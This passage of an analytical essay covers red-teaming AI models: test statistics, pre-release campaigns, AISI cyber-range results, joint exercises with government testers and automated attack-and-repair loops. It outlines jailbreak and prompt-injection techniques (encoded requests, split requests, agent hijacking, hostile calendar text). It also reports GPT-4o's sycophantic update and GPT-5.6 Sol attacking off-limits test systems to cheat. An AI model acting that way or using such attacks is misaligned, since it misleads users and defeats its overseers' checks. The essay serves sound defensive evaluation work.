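The Pentagon has not yet produced comparable evidence about AI. In 2023, DOT&E's cyber programme held discussion exercises to prepare for testing AI systems. In October 2024, it took part in an event that set attacking and defending AI tools against each other, and during fiscal year 2025 it hosted three working groups on methods. For now, the network evidence applies to AI models only by analogy, and the analogy is weakest for checking repairs.

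Engineers can check many repairs to network defences exactly, because a simple detection rule gives the same answer every time it sees the same record. If a rule should raise an alert whenever an employee's account starts forwarding mail outside the company, one test shows whether it works for that case. Some defences are less predictable, including software that looks for unusual behaviour and the analysts who read the alerts.

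An AI model's answers usually involve some randomness, so the same jailbreak may fail nine times and work on the tenth. Suppose a jailbreak works on 30% of attempts before a repair and 1% after it. A tester who reruns it 20 times after the repair has about an 82% chance of seeing no successes (0.99^20), and might wrongly conclude that the flaw is gone. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, the tester needs about 300 attempts, assuming the attempts are independent.

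Whether a 1% success rate is acceptable depends partly on how many attempts an attacker gets. Someone who can try 300 times will probably succeed. If the developer notices the attempts and closes the account after five, the chance falls to about 5%, unless the attacker opens new accounts. Developers therefore have to judge the repair to the model and the monitoring of accounts together.

Repairs to AI models can also have wider side effects. A new rule for forwarded mail leaves the company's other rules unchanged, and an engineer can estimate its false alarms in advance, but retraining a model changes the internal numbers it uses for all its answers. A model trained to refuse a dangerous chemistry question might start refusing to help with a student's homework, or become easier to trick in some other way. Adjusting a separate classifier is safer in this respect because it leaves the main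 model unchanged, though a stricter classifier may still block more harmless requests. After either kind of repair, the team needs to rerun old attacks, try new ones and check that ordinary users still get help.

The case for testing over a long period applies better to AI models. The standing red teams found more partly because they had time to explore and partly because the networks kept changing. AI developers also change their models and connect them to new tools, and outsiders keep inventing attacks. There is probably also a gap between what AI developers record and what they act on. A developer may store a conversation containing an attack but fail to flag it, or flag it but have nobody read it in time. Counting these failures separately would show whether the developer needs a better detector or more reviewers.

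AI developers have a large advantage over the Pentagon, whose red teams could seldom launch fully realistic attacks because those might have disrupted live operations. A developer can attack a private copy of its model thousands of times without affecting any users. It can also run the same new attacks on the versions from before and after a repair. Since the two versions are otherwise identical, a clear difference in how often the attacks succeed must come from the repair. The staff who review suspicious accounts are harder to test this way because they can't be copied.

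## What a single campaign before release can and cannot show

Before launch, a developer controls every copy of its model and can fix a flaw before any outsider exploits it. A testing campaign during this period can change the terms of the launch or stop it, but its results apply only to the version tested and to the attacks the testers thought of in the time they had.

### From recruiting testers to the launch decision

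In early 2022, OpenAI brought in outside experts to test its image generator DALL-E 2 (OpenAI, *Advancing red teaming with people and AI*, 2024). Its early campaigns relied mainly on people trying attacks by hand. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company ran such campaigns by late 2024.

OpenAI first decides which harms to look for, who might cause them and who would suffer. For GPT-4, it gave priority to the natural sciences, cybersecurity and signs that the model might seek power. For the image generator DALL-E 3, it gave more weight to misleading pictures and bias. These priorities determine whom it recruits. It has also put out an open call for experts from various fields.

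The company then chooses which version of the model the testers will attack. A version without safeguards lets them see what the model can do, but the developer will still change it, so some findings will be obsolete by launch. A nearly finished version lets them look for holes in the safeguards, but it may still lack the monitoring and the action against accounts that protect the released product. Ahmad and colleagues point out that only a test after release covers all the defences in use.

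Some testers get a list of specific threats, while others explore freely. They may use the ordinary product, a programming interface that lets them run many attacks automatically, or a special platform that shows several answers side by side. For each finding, they record the prompt, the model's answer, the type of harm and how serious they think it is.

OpenAI's staff then check the findings against the company's policies, and sometimes no policy applies. Testers of GPT-4o's voice mode found that the model occasionally imitated the user's voice without being asked. In response, OpenAI added safeguards and a test that detects when the model uses a voice that isn't approved.

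The testers' prompts can also become automated tests. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI had GPT-4 write many variations on these prompts. A classifier then checked whether the language model that passes requests to DALL-E 3 refused each harmful request or rewrote it well enough. Ahmad and colleagues consider this reuse essential because campaigns with human experts are so slow and expensive.

By 2026, AI models were doing much of the attacking. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used automated red-teamers to write jailbreaks, and took half the prompts in its fixed tests from an attacker not used in Astra's training. This helps check whether the model also resists unfamiliar attacks. Outside organizations tested the model too. Gray Swan tested prompt injection, Irregular tested hacking ability, and SecureBio, a nonprofit, tested knowledge of biology.

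Only some of this testing is red teaming in the strict sense. OpenAI distinguishes red teaming, which attacks particular safeguards, from "probing", in which experts judge what a model can do. The launch decision depends on both, since a weak safeguard matters more in a model that can do serious harm.

### The power to stop a launch

A campaign before release can lead developers to fix a weakness before attackers have time to exploit it. DALL-E 2's testers found "visual synonyms", wording that got around the ban on sexually explicit pictures, and OpenAI strengthened the defences before it released the system.

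Early findings can also change how a company handles a model internally. In August 2026, while Astra was still in development, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability, a level that none of its earlier models had reached. A model reaches this level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. OpenAI encrypted the saved versions of the model, monitored its use of tools, and kept staff on call to stop it. The company also paused work that did not comply with the new rules. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on launch day in September, confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level and described stronger safeguards for the public version.

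A developer can also withhold a model before release, which is much easier than withdrawing it once millions of people depend on it. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that Anthropic described its model Claude Mythos as too powerful for general release.

But a campaign only has this power if someone is prepared to act on bad results. Ahmad and colleagues recommend pairing red teaming with thresholds that outsiders set, and with clear responsibility for the risks testers discover. Without a threshold, a company under pressure to launch can look at the results and then decide they are good enough.

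### Models that anyone can download

Thorough testing before release matters most for models with open weights. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and once a developer publishes them, anyone can download and run a copy. The developer cannot recall these copies or make their owners install a fix.

The developer also loses most of its other defences. Users can leave out a classifier that comes with the model and retrain their own copies to weaken the refusals. The developer cannot see their conversations or close their accounts. The pre-release campaign is therefore the last chance to repair every copy. Testers should attack the model as a hostile user could, with the classifier removed and after trying to train the refusals away.

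If the refusals do not survive this, the developer can try to remove the dangerous ability itself or decide not to publish the weights. It could also offer the model through its own service for a few months, fix the flaws that users and attackers reveal, and then publish the weights.

Testing after publication can still help the developer train its next model. Companies that run copies for their own customers can also install an improved version, but people who want the flawed version can keep it.

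### A model that changes after its test

A hosted model, which users reach through the developer's own service, is easier to repair but also easier to change. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. One, completed on 25 April 2025, made the model flatter users, endorse their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

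OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One rewarded the model for answers that users had given a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting flattery. Testing each change separately would not have revealed this combined effect.

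The results of OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. None of the tests required for launch measured flattery. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released the update because the other results were positive, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

OpenAI saw the problem after two days of monitoring the model in use. Late on Sunday 27 April, it changed the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

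This was a failure of review that involved no attacker, and better testing before launch might have prevented it. OpenAI has since added tests for flattery and said it would let concerns about behaviour block a launch. The case still shows the risk of relying on one campaign. At the time, OpenAI reserved red teaming for frontier models and risky new products, so an update it expected to be "fairly subtle" would not normally have qualified, however thoroughly red teams had tested the original GPT-4o.

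New tools also add attack surface to an unchanged model. Twenty-six days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added an appendix to the model's safety report about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. A campaign that tested Astra only as a chatbot would have missed attacks on an agent that keeps working when its user isn't watching.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has needed longer to jailbreak some newer models, but attackers can study a released model for months and learn how to get past it. In cyber jailbreak tests before Astra's launch, OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5% of requests and its older model GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Such comparisons favour the newer model. For the fixed set of jailbreaks in Astra's system card, OpenAI had told its automated attackers to get past earlier GPT models, so those models were bound to do worse.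 Astra's score may also fall once attackers have had time to work on it.

### Hacking ability from April to December 2026

Findings about what AI models can do may go out of date even faster. AISI measures hacking ability on "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. Over eight months in 2026, AI models went from occasionally beating a weakly defended range to reliably beating a hardened one.

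| Reported | Model | Range | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones, a small company network with weak defences | 3 of 10 |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower, an industrial control system | None |
| May | Newer version of Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Newer version of Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy, a hardened company network | None |
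| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | Every completed run |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | All 12 |

The Last Ones requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, AISI cautioned that its ranges had no active defenders and that the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. It could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended network. It also expected better results with more computing power, since the model was still improving when it reached AISI's limit.

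One of the April findings, that Mythos Preview failed Cooling Tower, held for about a month. A newer version passed in May, which The Decoder noted no model had done before. Both versions had the same name, so anyone relying on the April result would have had to check which one they were using.

For Zero Energy, AISI added stronger security and did not deliberately leave any way in. The models received only a goal and had to work out how to gain control of the research department's Windows computers, building or repairing their own tools as they went. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that AISI had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer".

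The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not apply to the versions the public uses. Nobody was defending the network, and AISI had turned off a Windows security feature for technical reasons. A setup error also let the models reach protected parts of the network without first breaking into the outer machines.

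Even so, the result affects how to read an earlier finding about the same model. Irregular, the outside firm that tested GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability, wrote in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the abilities it observed "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Three months after the launch, AISI reported that the model had beaten Zero Energy every time. Both findings may be correct, because the targets differed and Zero Energy lacked some defences. But a company that took Irregular's result as proof that its own hardened network was safe from Astra would have been too confident.

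### What ten thousand clean trials allow

A test can easily miss a rare flaw, such as the jailbreak that still works on 1% of attempts after a repair. The same kind of calculation gives the risk that could remain when every attempt fails. Suppose a developer makes 10,000 attempts to jailbreak a model and all of them fail. If each attempt independently has the same chance *p* of success, the chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit on *p* is the value at which this chance drops to 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives a limit of about 3/*n*, or 0.03% for 10,000 attempts.

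For 10,000 clean attempts, the limit is 0.03%, or 300 successes in a million. The true rate may be much lower, or zero. But a model with a true rate of 0.03% would still pass this test about one time in twenty. To lower the limit to one in a million, the developer would need about three million clean attempts.

These small rates matter because so many people use the models. If one in a thousand of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in 2025 had tried one attack a week, they would have made 500,000 attempts each week. At a success rate of 0.03%, 150 of those would have worked.

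Real attackers can do much better than the limit suggests. The calculation treats the test as a random sample of the attacks the model will face, but attackers don't choose at random. They change their approach after each refusal, and when something works they repeat it and tell others. A jailbreak too unusual to appear in a random sample of 10,000 could still succeed nearly every time for someone who knows it.

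Repeating the same attacks also makes a test look larger than it is. If the 10,000 attempts consist of 100 different attacks, each tried 100 times, the developer has learned a lot about those 100 attacks. For attacks it hasn't tried, the sample is closer to 100 than to 10,000, and the limit is about 3%. Even that figure assumes that the 100 attacks are typical of what real attackers would try.

OpenAI gives a similar warning about one of Astra's perfect scores. To test whether models would cheat, OpenAI gave them extremely hard hacking puzzles and hid a second answer in the surrounding test system, which was off limits. GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on the hiding places in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI notes that the test covers only two planted services in an unusual situation, so it is limited evidence of how Astra would behave elsewhere.

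Failures that cluster in certain scenarios make it hard to predict what a persistent attacker could achieve. In Gray Swan's prompt-injection tests, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded against Astra in an estimated 8.5% of scenarios, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt against Astra had about a 0.6% chance of success in every scenario, an attacker with 150 attempts would succeed in about 59% of them. If Astra instead always failed in 8.5% of scenarios and never in the rest, extra attempts would not help the attacker. The developer would need a different fix in each case. OpenAI also plots the success rates for one and ten attempts, which helps distinguish the two cases.

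### Yearly or monthly tests

If flaws can appear at any time, the developer has to choose between occasional thorough tests and frequent cheaper ones. Suppose tests take place every *T* months, and each has a probability *d* of finding a particular flaw. The flaw appears at a random moment, so the next test is on average *T*/2 months away. It takes 1/*d* tests on average to find the flaw, and each test after the first adds another *T* months. The average time before anyone finds it is therefore

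*T*/2 + *T*(1/*d* − 1) = *T*(1/*d* − 1/2).

A thorough yearly test with a 60% chance of finding a given flaw leaves it undiscovered for 14 months on average. A monthly test with only a 30% chance finds it in about 2.8 months, and a monthly test would need only about a 7% chance each time to match the yearly one. Twelve small tests may cost more than one large one, however, and these averages exclude the time needed for repairs.

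Testing only before launch does worse than either schedule. If the campaign has a 60% chance of finding each flaw, it misses 40% of the flaws present at launch and every flaw that a later update introduces. These remain until a user, an outside researcher or an attacker finds them.

The formula assumes that a test which misses a flaw has the same chance of finding it next time. A regression suite doesn't meet this assumption, because it repeats the same attacks. If none of them triggers the flaw in January, they probably won't in February either, unless the model has changed. A monthly test needs new attacks to keep the same chance of finding the flaw.

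The cheaper test cannot find some flaws at all. Suppose a monthly test sends a model thousands of single messages, but the flaw appears only when an agent reads a hostile email and acts on it two days later. The monthly test's *d* for this flaw is zero, so that test will never find it. The yearly test might, if its testers have the time and tools to set up such an attack.

A developer can reduce this risk by using the monthly test to find most ordinary flaws sooner and the yearly campaign to look for those that take more time or skill to find. When testers discover a new kind of attack during the campaign, the developer can add a version of it to the monthly test.

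## Joint exercises between AI developers and government testers

Since about 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI have let government testers attack their models, told the testers how the safeguards work, and fixed flaws while the attacks continued. This is the clearest case so far of purple teaming on AI models. The testers come from AISI in Britain and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. They often return after a fix to look for a way around it.

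Most of the published detail comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, which have an interest in presenting the work as a success. OpenAI described it in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* and Anthropic in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, both published in September 2025. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that AISI received non-public tools and details of the safeguards, but leaves the companies to report the results. NIST also refers readers to the two companies' posts, and credits CAISI's research with "concrete security improvements".

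### What the testers could see

The government testers had more access than an ordinary attacker, who sees only an answer or a refusal to each request. Anthropic gave them several early versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, which detect and block jailbreaks, and kept supplying newer ones. It also provided models with different levels of protection, from none to full, so that testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then refine it against stronger defences. Anthropic explained how the safeguards fit together and shared a record of known flaws and the detailed rules on prohibited requests.

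They could also see the classifiers' scores as they worked. Suppose a classifier blocks anything scoring above 0.5. A tester's first attempt scores 0.97 and a reworded attempt scores 0.70. An ordinary user would get two identical refusals, but the tester learns that the rewording helped and can develop it further.

OpenAI gave AISI prototypes of its safeguards, models with some protections removed, and its internal guidance on biological misuse. AISI could read the reasoning OpenAI's monitoring models write when they judge a conversation, which can show why an attack failed. OpenAI also turned off individual defences so that AISI could find weaknesses in one that another would normally hide, and it switched off its account-banning system during the tests.

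From May to August 2025, AISI and OpenAI's teams met about once a week. The meetings continued through the July release of ChatGPT Agent, which can use websites and a computer on its user's behalf, and the August release of the GPT-5 model. Anthropic and its testers had daily contact during critical phases.

All of this access is voluntary, so developers can extend or withdraw it. In May 2026, Microsoft agreed to work with AISI on testing safeguards. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that four months later, Anthropic declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. AISI had been able to test the previous version, Mythos 5.

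### Two flaws that looked harmless

CAISI got early access to ChatGPT Agent, which helped its team understand how OpenAI had built the system. The team then attacked the released product and found two software flaws. At first, the team thought the flaws were useless because other security measures seemed to stop attackers from using them.

CAISI used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find the flaws in the agent, then combined them with agent hijacking, a known form of prompt injection. The combined attack got past several AI-based protections and worked about half the time. Under certain circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have controlled the computer systems the agent could reach during a session and posed as the user on websites where they had logged in.

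OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. According to Resnick, repairs at the Pentagon often took nine months or more when red and blue teams worked separately. Close contact probably helped OpenAI, but so did the type of flaws, since a company can change the software around its own hosted product much faster than it can retrain a model or the military can update its networks.

OpenAI had released the agent with these flaws, so its testing before launch had missed the combined attack. Specialists working apart could easily miss it too, because a conventional security tester might dismiss the software flaws as harmless and a prompt injection specialist might never examine the surrounding software. CAISI's team included people with both kinds of expertise.

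### Blocking one attack or rebuilding the defence

The government testers found several ways past Anthropic's classifiers. Some attacks added false notes to the text, which led early classifiers to let harmful material through. Others disguised harmful requests with codes or split them into harmless-looking pieces. Anthropic patched the first weakness and improved its detection of the disguised requests.

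One universal jailbreak encoded harmful exchanges in a way that Anthropic's standard detection missed. Similar attacks might still have worked if Anthropic had blocked only that encoding, so it restructured its safeguard architecture to address the whole class of attacks.

In the biosecurity work with OpenAI, AISI produced more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product, others to correct how it enforced its policies or to train the classifiers further. Several flaws in how OpenAI had configured the product let harmful material in or out without triggering moderation. Testing the model or a classifier alone would not have revealed them. OpenAI also kept a set of AISI's universal jailbreaks to measure whether its monitoring was improving.

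*Our 2025 year in review*, by AISI's director (Beaumont, 2025), reports that the biosecurity work with both companies found "dozens" of vulnerabilities, including new routes to universal jailbreaks. The count doesn't show how serious the typical flaw was or how many the companies had already found.

### Did the testers check the repairs?

The companies have published more about what they repaired than about how the repairs performed afterwards.

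| Testers and target | Repair | Time to repair | Result of retesting |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, ChatGPT Agent, 2025 | Fix for the combined attack | One business day | Not reported |
| AISI, OpenAI's biosecurity safeguards, 2025 | Changes to the product, enforcement and classifiers | Not reported | Universal jailbreaks became harder to develop |
| CAISI and AISI, Anthropic's classifiers, up to September 2025 | Patches, better detection and a new architecture | Not reported | Testers received newer versions, but no results for individual repairs |
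| AISI, GPT-5.5, spring 2026 | Several updates | Not reported | AISI could not verify the final version |
| AISI, GPT-5.6, up to July 2026 | Fixes for the jailbreaks AISI reported | Done by launch | AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round |

The biosecurity work with OpenAI followed the purple-team cycle most closely. AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and AISI attacked again. AISI concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. Towards the end, its testers needed sophisticated techniques to get a universal jailbreak past all the defences, and they set off many alarms while developing one.

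The Decoder reports that AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. It worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged, including tasks in which the model acts as an agent over several steps. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem in the deployed version kept AISI from establishing how well the final ones worked. A joint exercise can therefore lead to a fix without anyone outside the company knowing whether it works in the public version.

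According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), AISI tested the next model in several rounds and found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in each, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding software flaws and developing exploits for them, apparently with no loss of skill. OpenAI reproduced the reported jailbreaks and worked to block them before launch, but AISI still expected further testing to find similar ones.

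This happened more than a year after AISI began attacking OpenAI's biosecurity safeguards. The fixes for GPT-5.6 may well have stopped the attacks that AISI reported, but if a tester can find a similar one in an afternoon, a skilled attacker might too. The amount of work testers need to find the next flaw is therefore a better measure of progress than the share of reported flaws that a company has fixed.

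### From ten minutes to seven hours

In December 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared how long an expert needed to find a universal jailbreak in two leading systems released six months apart. Finding and applying a jailbreak for biological misuse took 10 minutes on the earlier system and more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, on the later one. AISI expects a novice would have needed far longer.

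The first expert used a jailbreak that was already public, while the second had to invent one. Blocking a single well-known attack could therefore account for much of the increase. AISI also doesn't name the systems, so they may come from different companies. In that case the figure would partly reflect a difference between companies, not an improvement over six months.

The comparison also rests on one test of each system, and search times can vary a lot by luck. Suppose an expert has a constant chance of success in each minute of searching. If the two systems were equally strong, the probability that the second search would take at least *r* times as long as the first is 1/(1 + *r*), which is about 2.3% for *r* = 42 (seven hours against ten minutes). Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference. But on the same assumption, the 95% interval for the true ratio runs from about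 1.1 to 1,600, so "40-fold" is far more precise than the evidence allows.

AISI chose biological misuse as an example because it is one of the most heavily defended areas. It found much less progress in other areas and for some other systems, a few of which were still vulnerable to basic jailbreaks that anyone could look up. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by AISI's Xander Davies, gives the time needed to jailbreak the latest models as about 30 minutes to five hours, depending on the company. AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

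The figures from 2026 don't continue the steep rise. Six hours for GPT-5.5 is slightly less than the seven hours reported in 2025, and AISI often needed only hours for GPT-5.6. But the later tests concerned cyber misuse, where defenders have to allow a lot of legitimate work that resembles an attack. AISI had also improved its methods, introducing an automated technique in February 2026 that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. When software does much of the searching, hours of expert time no longer measure the total effort, so defences could have become stronger even if the figure stayed steady. Attackers with similar software could also need less time.

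To follow the trend, AISI would need to repeat its tests with the same kinds of requests, the same access and a fixed budget for experts and computing. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, has proposed that CAISI and the National Security Agency meet monthly with developers to monitor the balance between attack and defence. Those meetings would be more useful if participants could discuss results from such repeated tests.

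### When is a jailbreak serious?

The time testers take to find a jailbreak shows how hard it is to find, but not how much harm it could do. Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks that considers four things: how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of task it works for, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack, and how easily attackers can obtain it. The levels run from 0 to 4, each several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new is rated 0.

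An agreed scale would help because a red team and a blue team that disagree about whether something is a flaw cannot agree on whether a repair has worked. A dispute over Anthropic's Fable 5 shows the problem. In June 2026, the security expert Katie Moussouris told *The Atlantic* that Anthropic had shown her a White House report on a jailbreak of the model. According to her account, quoted in Willison (2026), Fable refused to review deliberately insecure code for security problems but complied when the government's experts asked it to fix the code. The experts then took further steps by hand. Moussouris saw this as the model working as intended for cyber defence.

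The US government lifted its export controls on Fable 5 at the end of that month. Anthropic had added safeguards, and it says that CAISI tested them and called them "extraordinarily strong", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. This was a retest by a government body, but nobody can compare it with AISI's results without knowing how many hours CAISI spent or which attacks it tried.

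### How much credit belongs to the collaboration?

AISI attributes the progress up to 2025 to companies using new safety training, adding real-time monitoring, and putting more effort into finding universal jailbreaks and fixing them quickly. The joint exercises contributed mainly to this last effort. The improvement didn't come automatically from models becoming more capable. In data from a public attack competition, general ability explained only about a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted attacks (R² = 0.097).

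Other testers worked on the same safeguards. OpenAI reports more than 5,000 hours of biosecurity testing across three campaigns, in addition to its work with AISI. For ChatGPT Agent, VentureBeat reports that 16 researchers with relevant doctorates made 110 attempts, 16 of which exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. Even without AISI, these testers might have discovered some of what it found.

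The case for crediting the collaboration is stronger for repairs that followed a particular discovery, such as CAISI's combined attack or the jailbreak that led Anthropic to rebuild its defences. Someone else might have found these flaws later, but users would have remained exposed until then.

A company could measure what government testers add by having them and its own red team attack the same version of a model separately. If the company's team finds 30 flaws and the government's team finds 20, with 12 on both lists, the government's team has added 8 that the company's team missed. The overlap also gives a rough estimate of the total number of flaws, which is 30 × 20 / 12 = 50. The two teams have found 38 between them, so about 12 remain.

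This estimate assumes that the teams search independently and that every flaw is equally easy to find. Some flaws are hard for every team to find, so more probably remain than estimated. The method also works only if the teams keep their findings separate at first, and weekly meetings prevent that.

### What could an outsider have done?

Both companies report that inside information made the testing more efficient. It helped testers concentrate on likely weak points, and a flaw found this way is worth fixing even if an outsider couldn't have found it. But a test with inside information doesn't show how long an ordinary attacker would take to find the same flaw. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the failures AISI found would be much harder for malicious users to find, because they lack AISI's access and expertise.

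OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra fit this pattern. Its own red team, which could read the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits. Four private firms, which could see the stage at which the safeguards had blocked them, found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's severity criteria. The comparison is only suggestive, because OpenAI's team also had a great deal of computing power and may have counted its jailbreaks differently.

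The exercise also did not test whether a ban would have come in time, because OpenAI had switched off bans for AISI's accounts. OpenAI argues that anyone developing a universal jailbreak against its biosecurity safeguards would probably set off enough alarms to be banned eventually. That is plausible, since AISI set off many alarms itself, but an attacker might spread the work over many accounts or finish before a reviewer reads the first alert.

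A blind test followed by an informed one would separate these effects. In the blind phase, government testers would use ordinary accounts and public information, with account bans active. Only a small control team at the company would know about the test, so the staff who review suspicious accounts would react as usual. The testers would record how many hours they spent, how many accounts they lost and how useful the model's harmful answers were.

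In the informed phase, the company would provide its documentation and live classifier scores, and switch off bans. The blind phase has to come first, as in the ECB's tests of banks, because testers can't forget what they have learned. A team that had already spent weeks on the blind phase would also be quicker in the informed one, so a fairer comparison could use a second team of similar skill that starts with full information.

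Suppose the blind team fails to find a universal jailbreak in 100 hours and loses 30 accounts to bans, while the informed team finds one in six hours. The model has a serious vulnerability, but the company's secrecy and bans make it hard for outsiders to find. If the blind team instead finds a jailbreak in eight hours and loses only one account, inside information made little difference, and the company should fix the vulnerability urgently.

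The testers could then try the informed team's jailbreak from a new, ordinary account. If it works the first time, only the difficulty of discovering it protects the public, and that protection would disappear if someone posted the jailbreak online. If monitoring blocks the account before they get anything useful, the company has some protection even after a leak.

A failed blind attack is weaker evidence of safety than it appears, because real attackers may have far more than 100 hours and could obtain documents from a former employee. A company should therefore give more weight to the informed result when deciding how much to rely on its defences. The blind result is more useful for deciding which flaws to fix first and for checking whether the people watching the accounts notice an attack.

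## Automated loops that attack a model and then repair it

In an attack-and-repair loop, one AI model attacks another, and the developer trains the target on the attacks that succeed. The loop automates much of the purple-team cycle and produces far more attacks than human testers could write. OpenAI has used it on its browser agent and in training its GPT models. The failure rates OpenAI publishes have fallen steeply, but most come from tests against its own automated attacker.

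### One round of the loop

Suppose the target is an agent that reads a user's email and calendar. One round might go like this:

1. The developer sets up a scenario. The user wants a list of this week's meetings, the attacker wants the agent to forward a private file, and the attacker may write only in the description of one calendar event.
2. The attacker, an automated red-teamer, writes a hostile description.
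3. The target works on the user's request in a simulation, where no real email goes out, and reads the description along the way.
4. A grader checks whether the agent forwarded the file and whether it listed the meetings. The grader can be a simple program or another AI model.
5. The developer trains the attacker to produce more attacks like those that worked. It also trains the target on them, so that the target learns to ignore the hostile text and finish the job. Training a model on successful attacks in this way is called adversarial training.
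6. The attacker tries again, now against the updated target.

*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) describes a small loop that uses jailbreaks. The attacker writes 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests, or 1,536 in all. The target answers, a classifier judges the answers, and the attacker trains on the results. The improved attacker then writes a second batch, after which the target trains too if at least four attacks have succeeded. For each successful attack, the target learns to prefer a short refusal to the harmful answer it gave. Other examples teach it to keep answering harmless requests.

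### The objective

The contest between attacker and target can be written as

min_θ max_φ E[*λS* − *C*].

*θ* is the set of internal numbers that determine the target's behaviour, and *φ* is the same for the attacker. *S* is 1 if the attack reaches its goal and 0 otherwise. *C* is 1 if the target completes the user's task and 0 otherwise. The weight *λ* sets how much a successful attack matters compared with an unfinished task, and E is the average over all scenarios and the randomness in both models' output. Training the attacker pushes the total up, and training the target pushes it down.

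Without *C*, the target could get a perfect score by doing nothing. Suppose *λ* is 2. An agent that stops work whenever it reads anything has *S* = 0 and *C* = 0, for a total of 0. An agent that finishes 90% of its tasks but obeys the attacker in 5% of them scores 2 × 0.05 − 0.9 = −0.8, which is better because the target is trained to minimize the total. If the developer raises *λ* to 20, the useful agent's total rises to 0.1, which is worse than the idle agent's 0. Setting *λ* too high can therefore train an agent to stop working.

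The formula is a simplification, since it also rewards the attacker for spoiling the user's task, whereas OpenAI rewards its attacker only for reaching the hostile goal within the rules. Jailbreaks need a different version of *C*, because the attacker is the user. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) mixes harmless requests into the target's training and rewards the target for answering them, so that it doesn't learn to refuse everything.

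*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) proves a safety guarantee for a similar contest. In this version, a grader scores each answer from −1 to 1, and a plain refusal scores zero. If the two sides reach an equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing its strategy alone, the target answers every prompt safely. The target can always refuse, so its average score at equilibrium must be at least zero. If some prompt still drew a harmful answer, the attacker could send it every time and push the average below zero, so the two sides would not be at equilibrium.

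The guarantee depends on the grader's accuracy, because "safe" means only that the grader gave the answer a score of zero or more. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that an exact equilibrium is hard to reach in practice. A real loop trains the target against the best attacks its attacker has found so far, and a better attacker might find others. The attack success rate measured inside the loop is therefore a lower limit on the rate the best possible attacker could achieve.

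### From research to a browser agent

Early automated attackers tended to produce either varied attacks or effective ones. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) tried to get both by first generating many different goals for an attacker and then looking for attacks that achieved them. *Purple-teaming LLMs with Adversarial Defender Training* (Zhou and colleagues, 2024) proposed PAD, which trains an attacker to draw out unsafe answers and a defender to recognise them and explain what is wrong, updating both in turn.

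Liu and colleagues had a single model play both attacker and defender. They trained it with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and becomes more likely to repeat what scores well. Half the starting requests were harmful and half were harmless, and the attacker could also win by getting the defender to refuse a harmless one.

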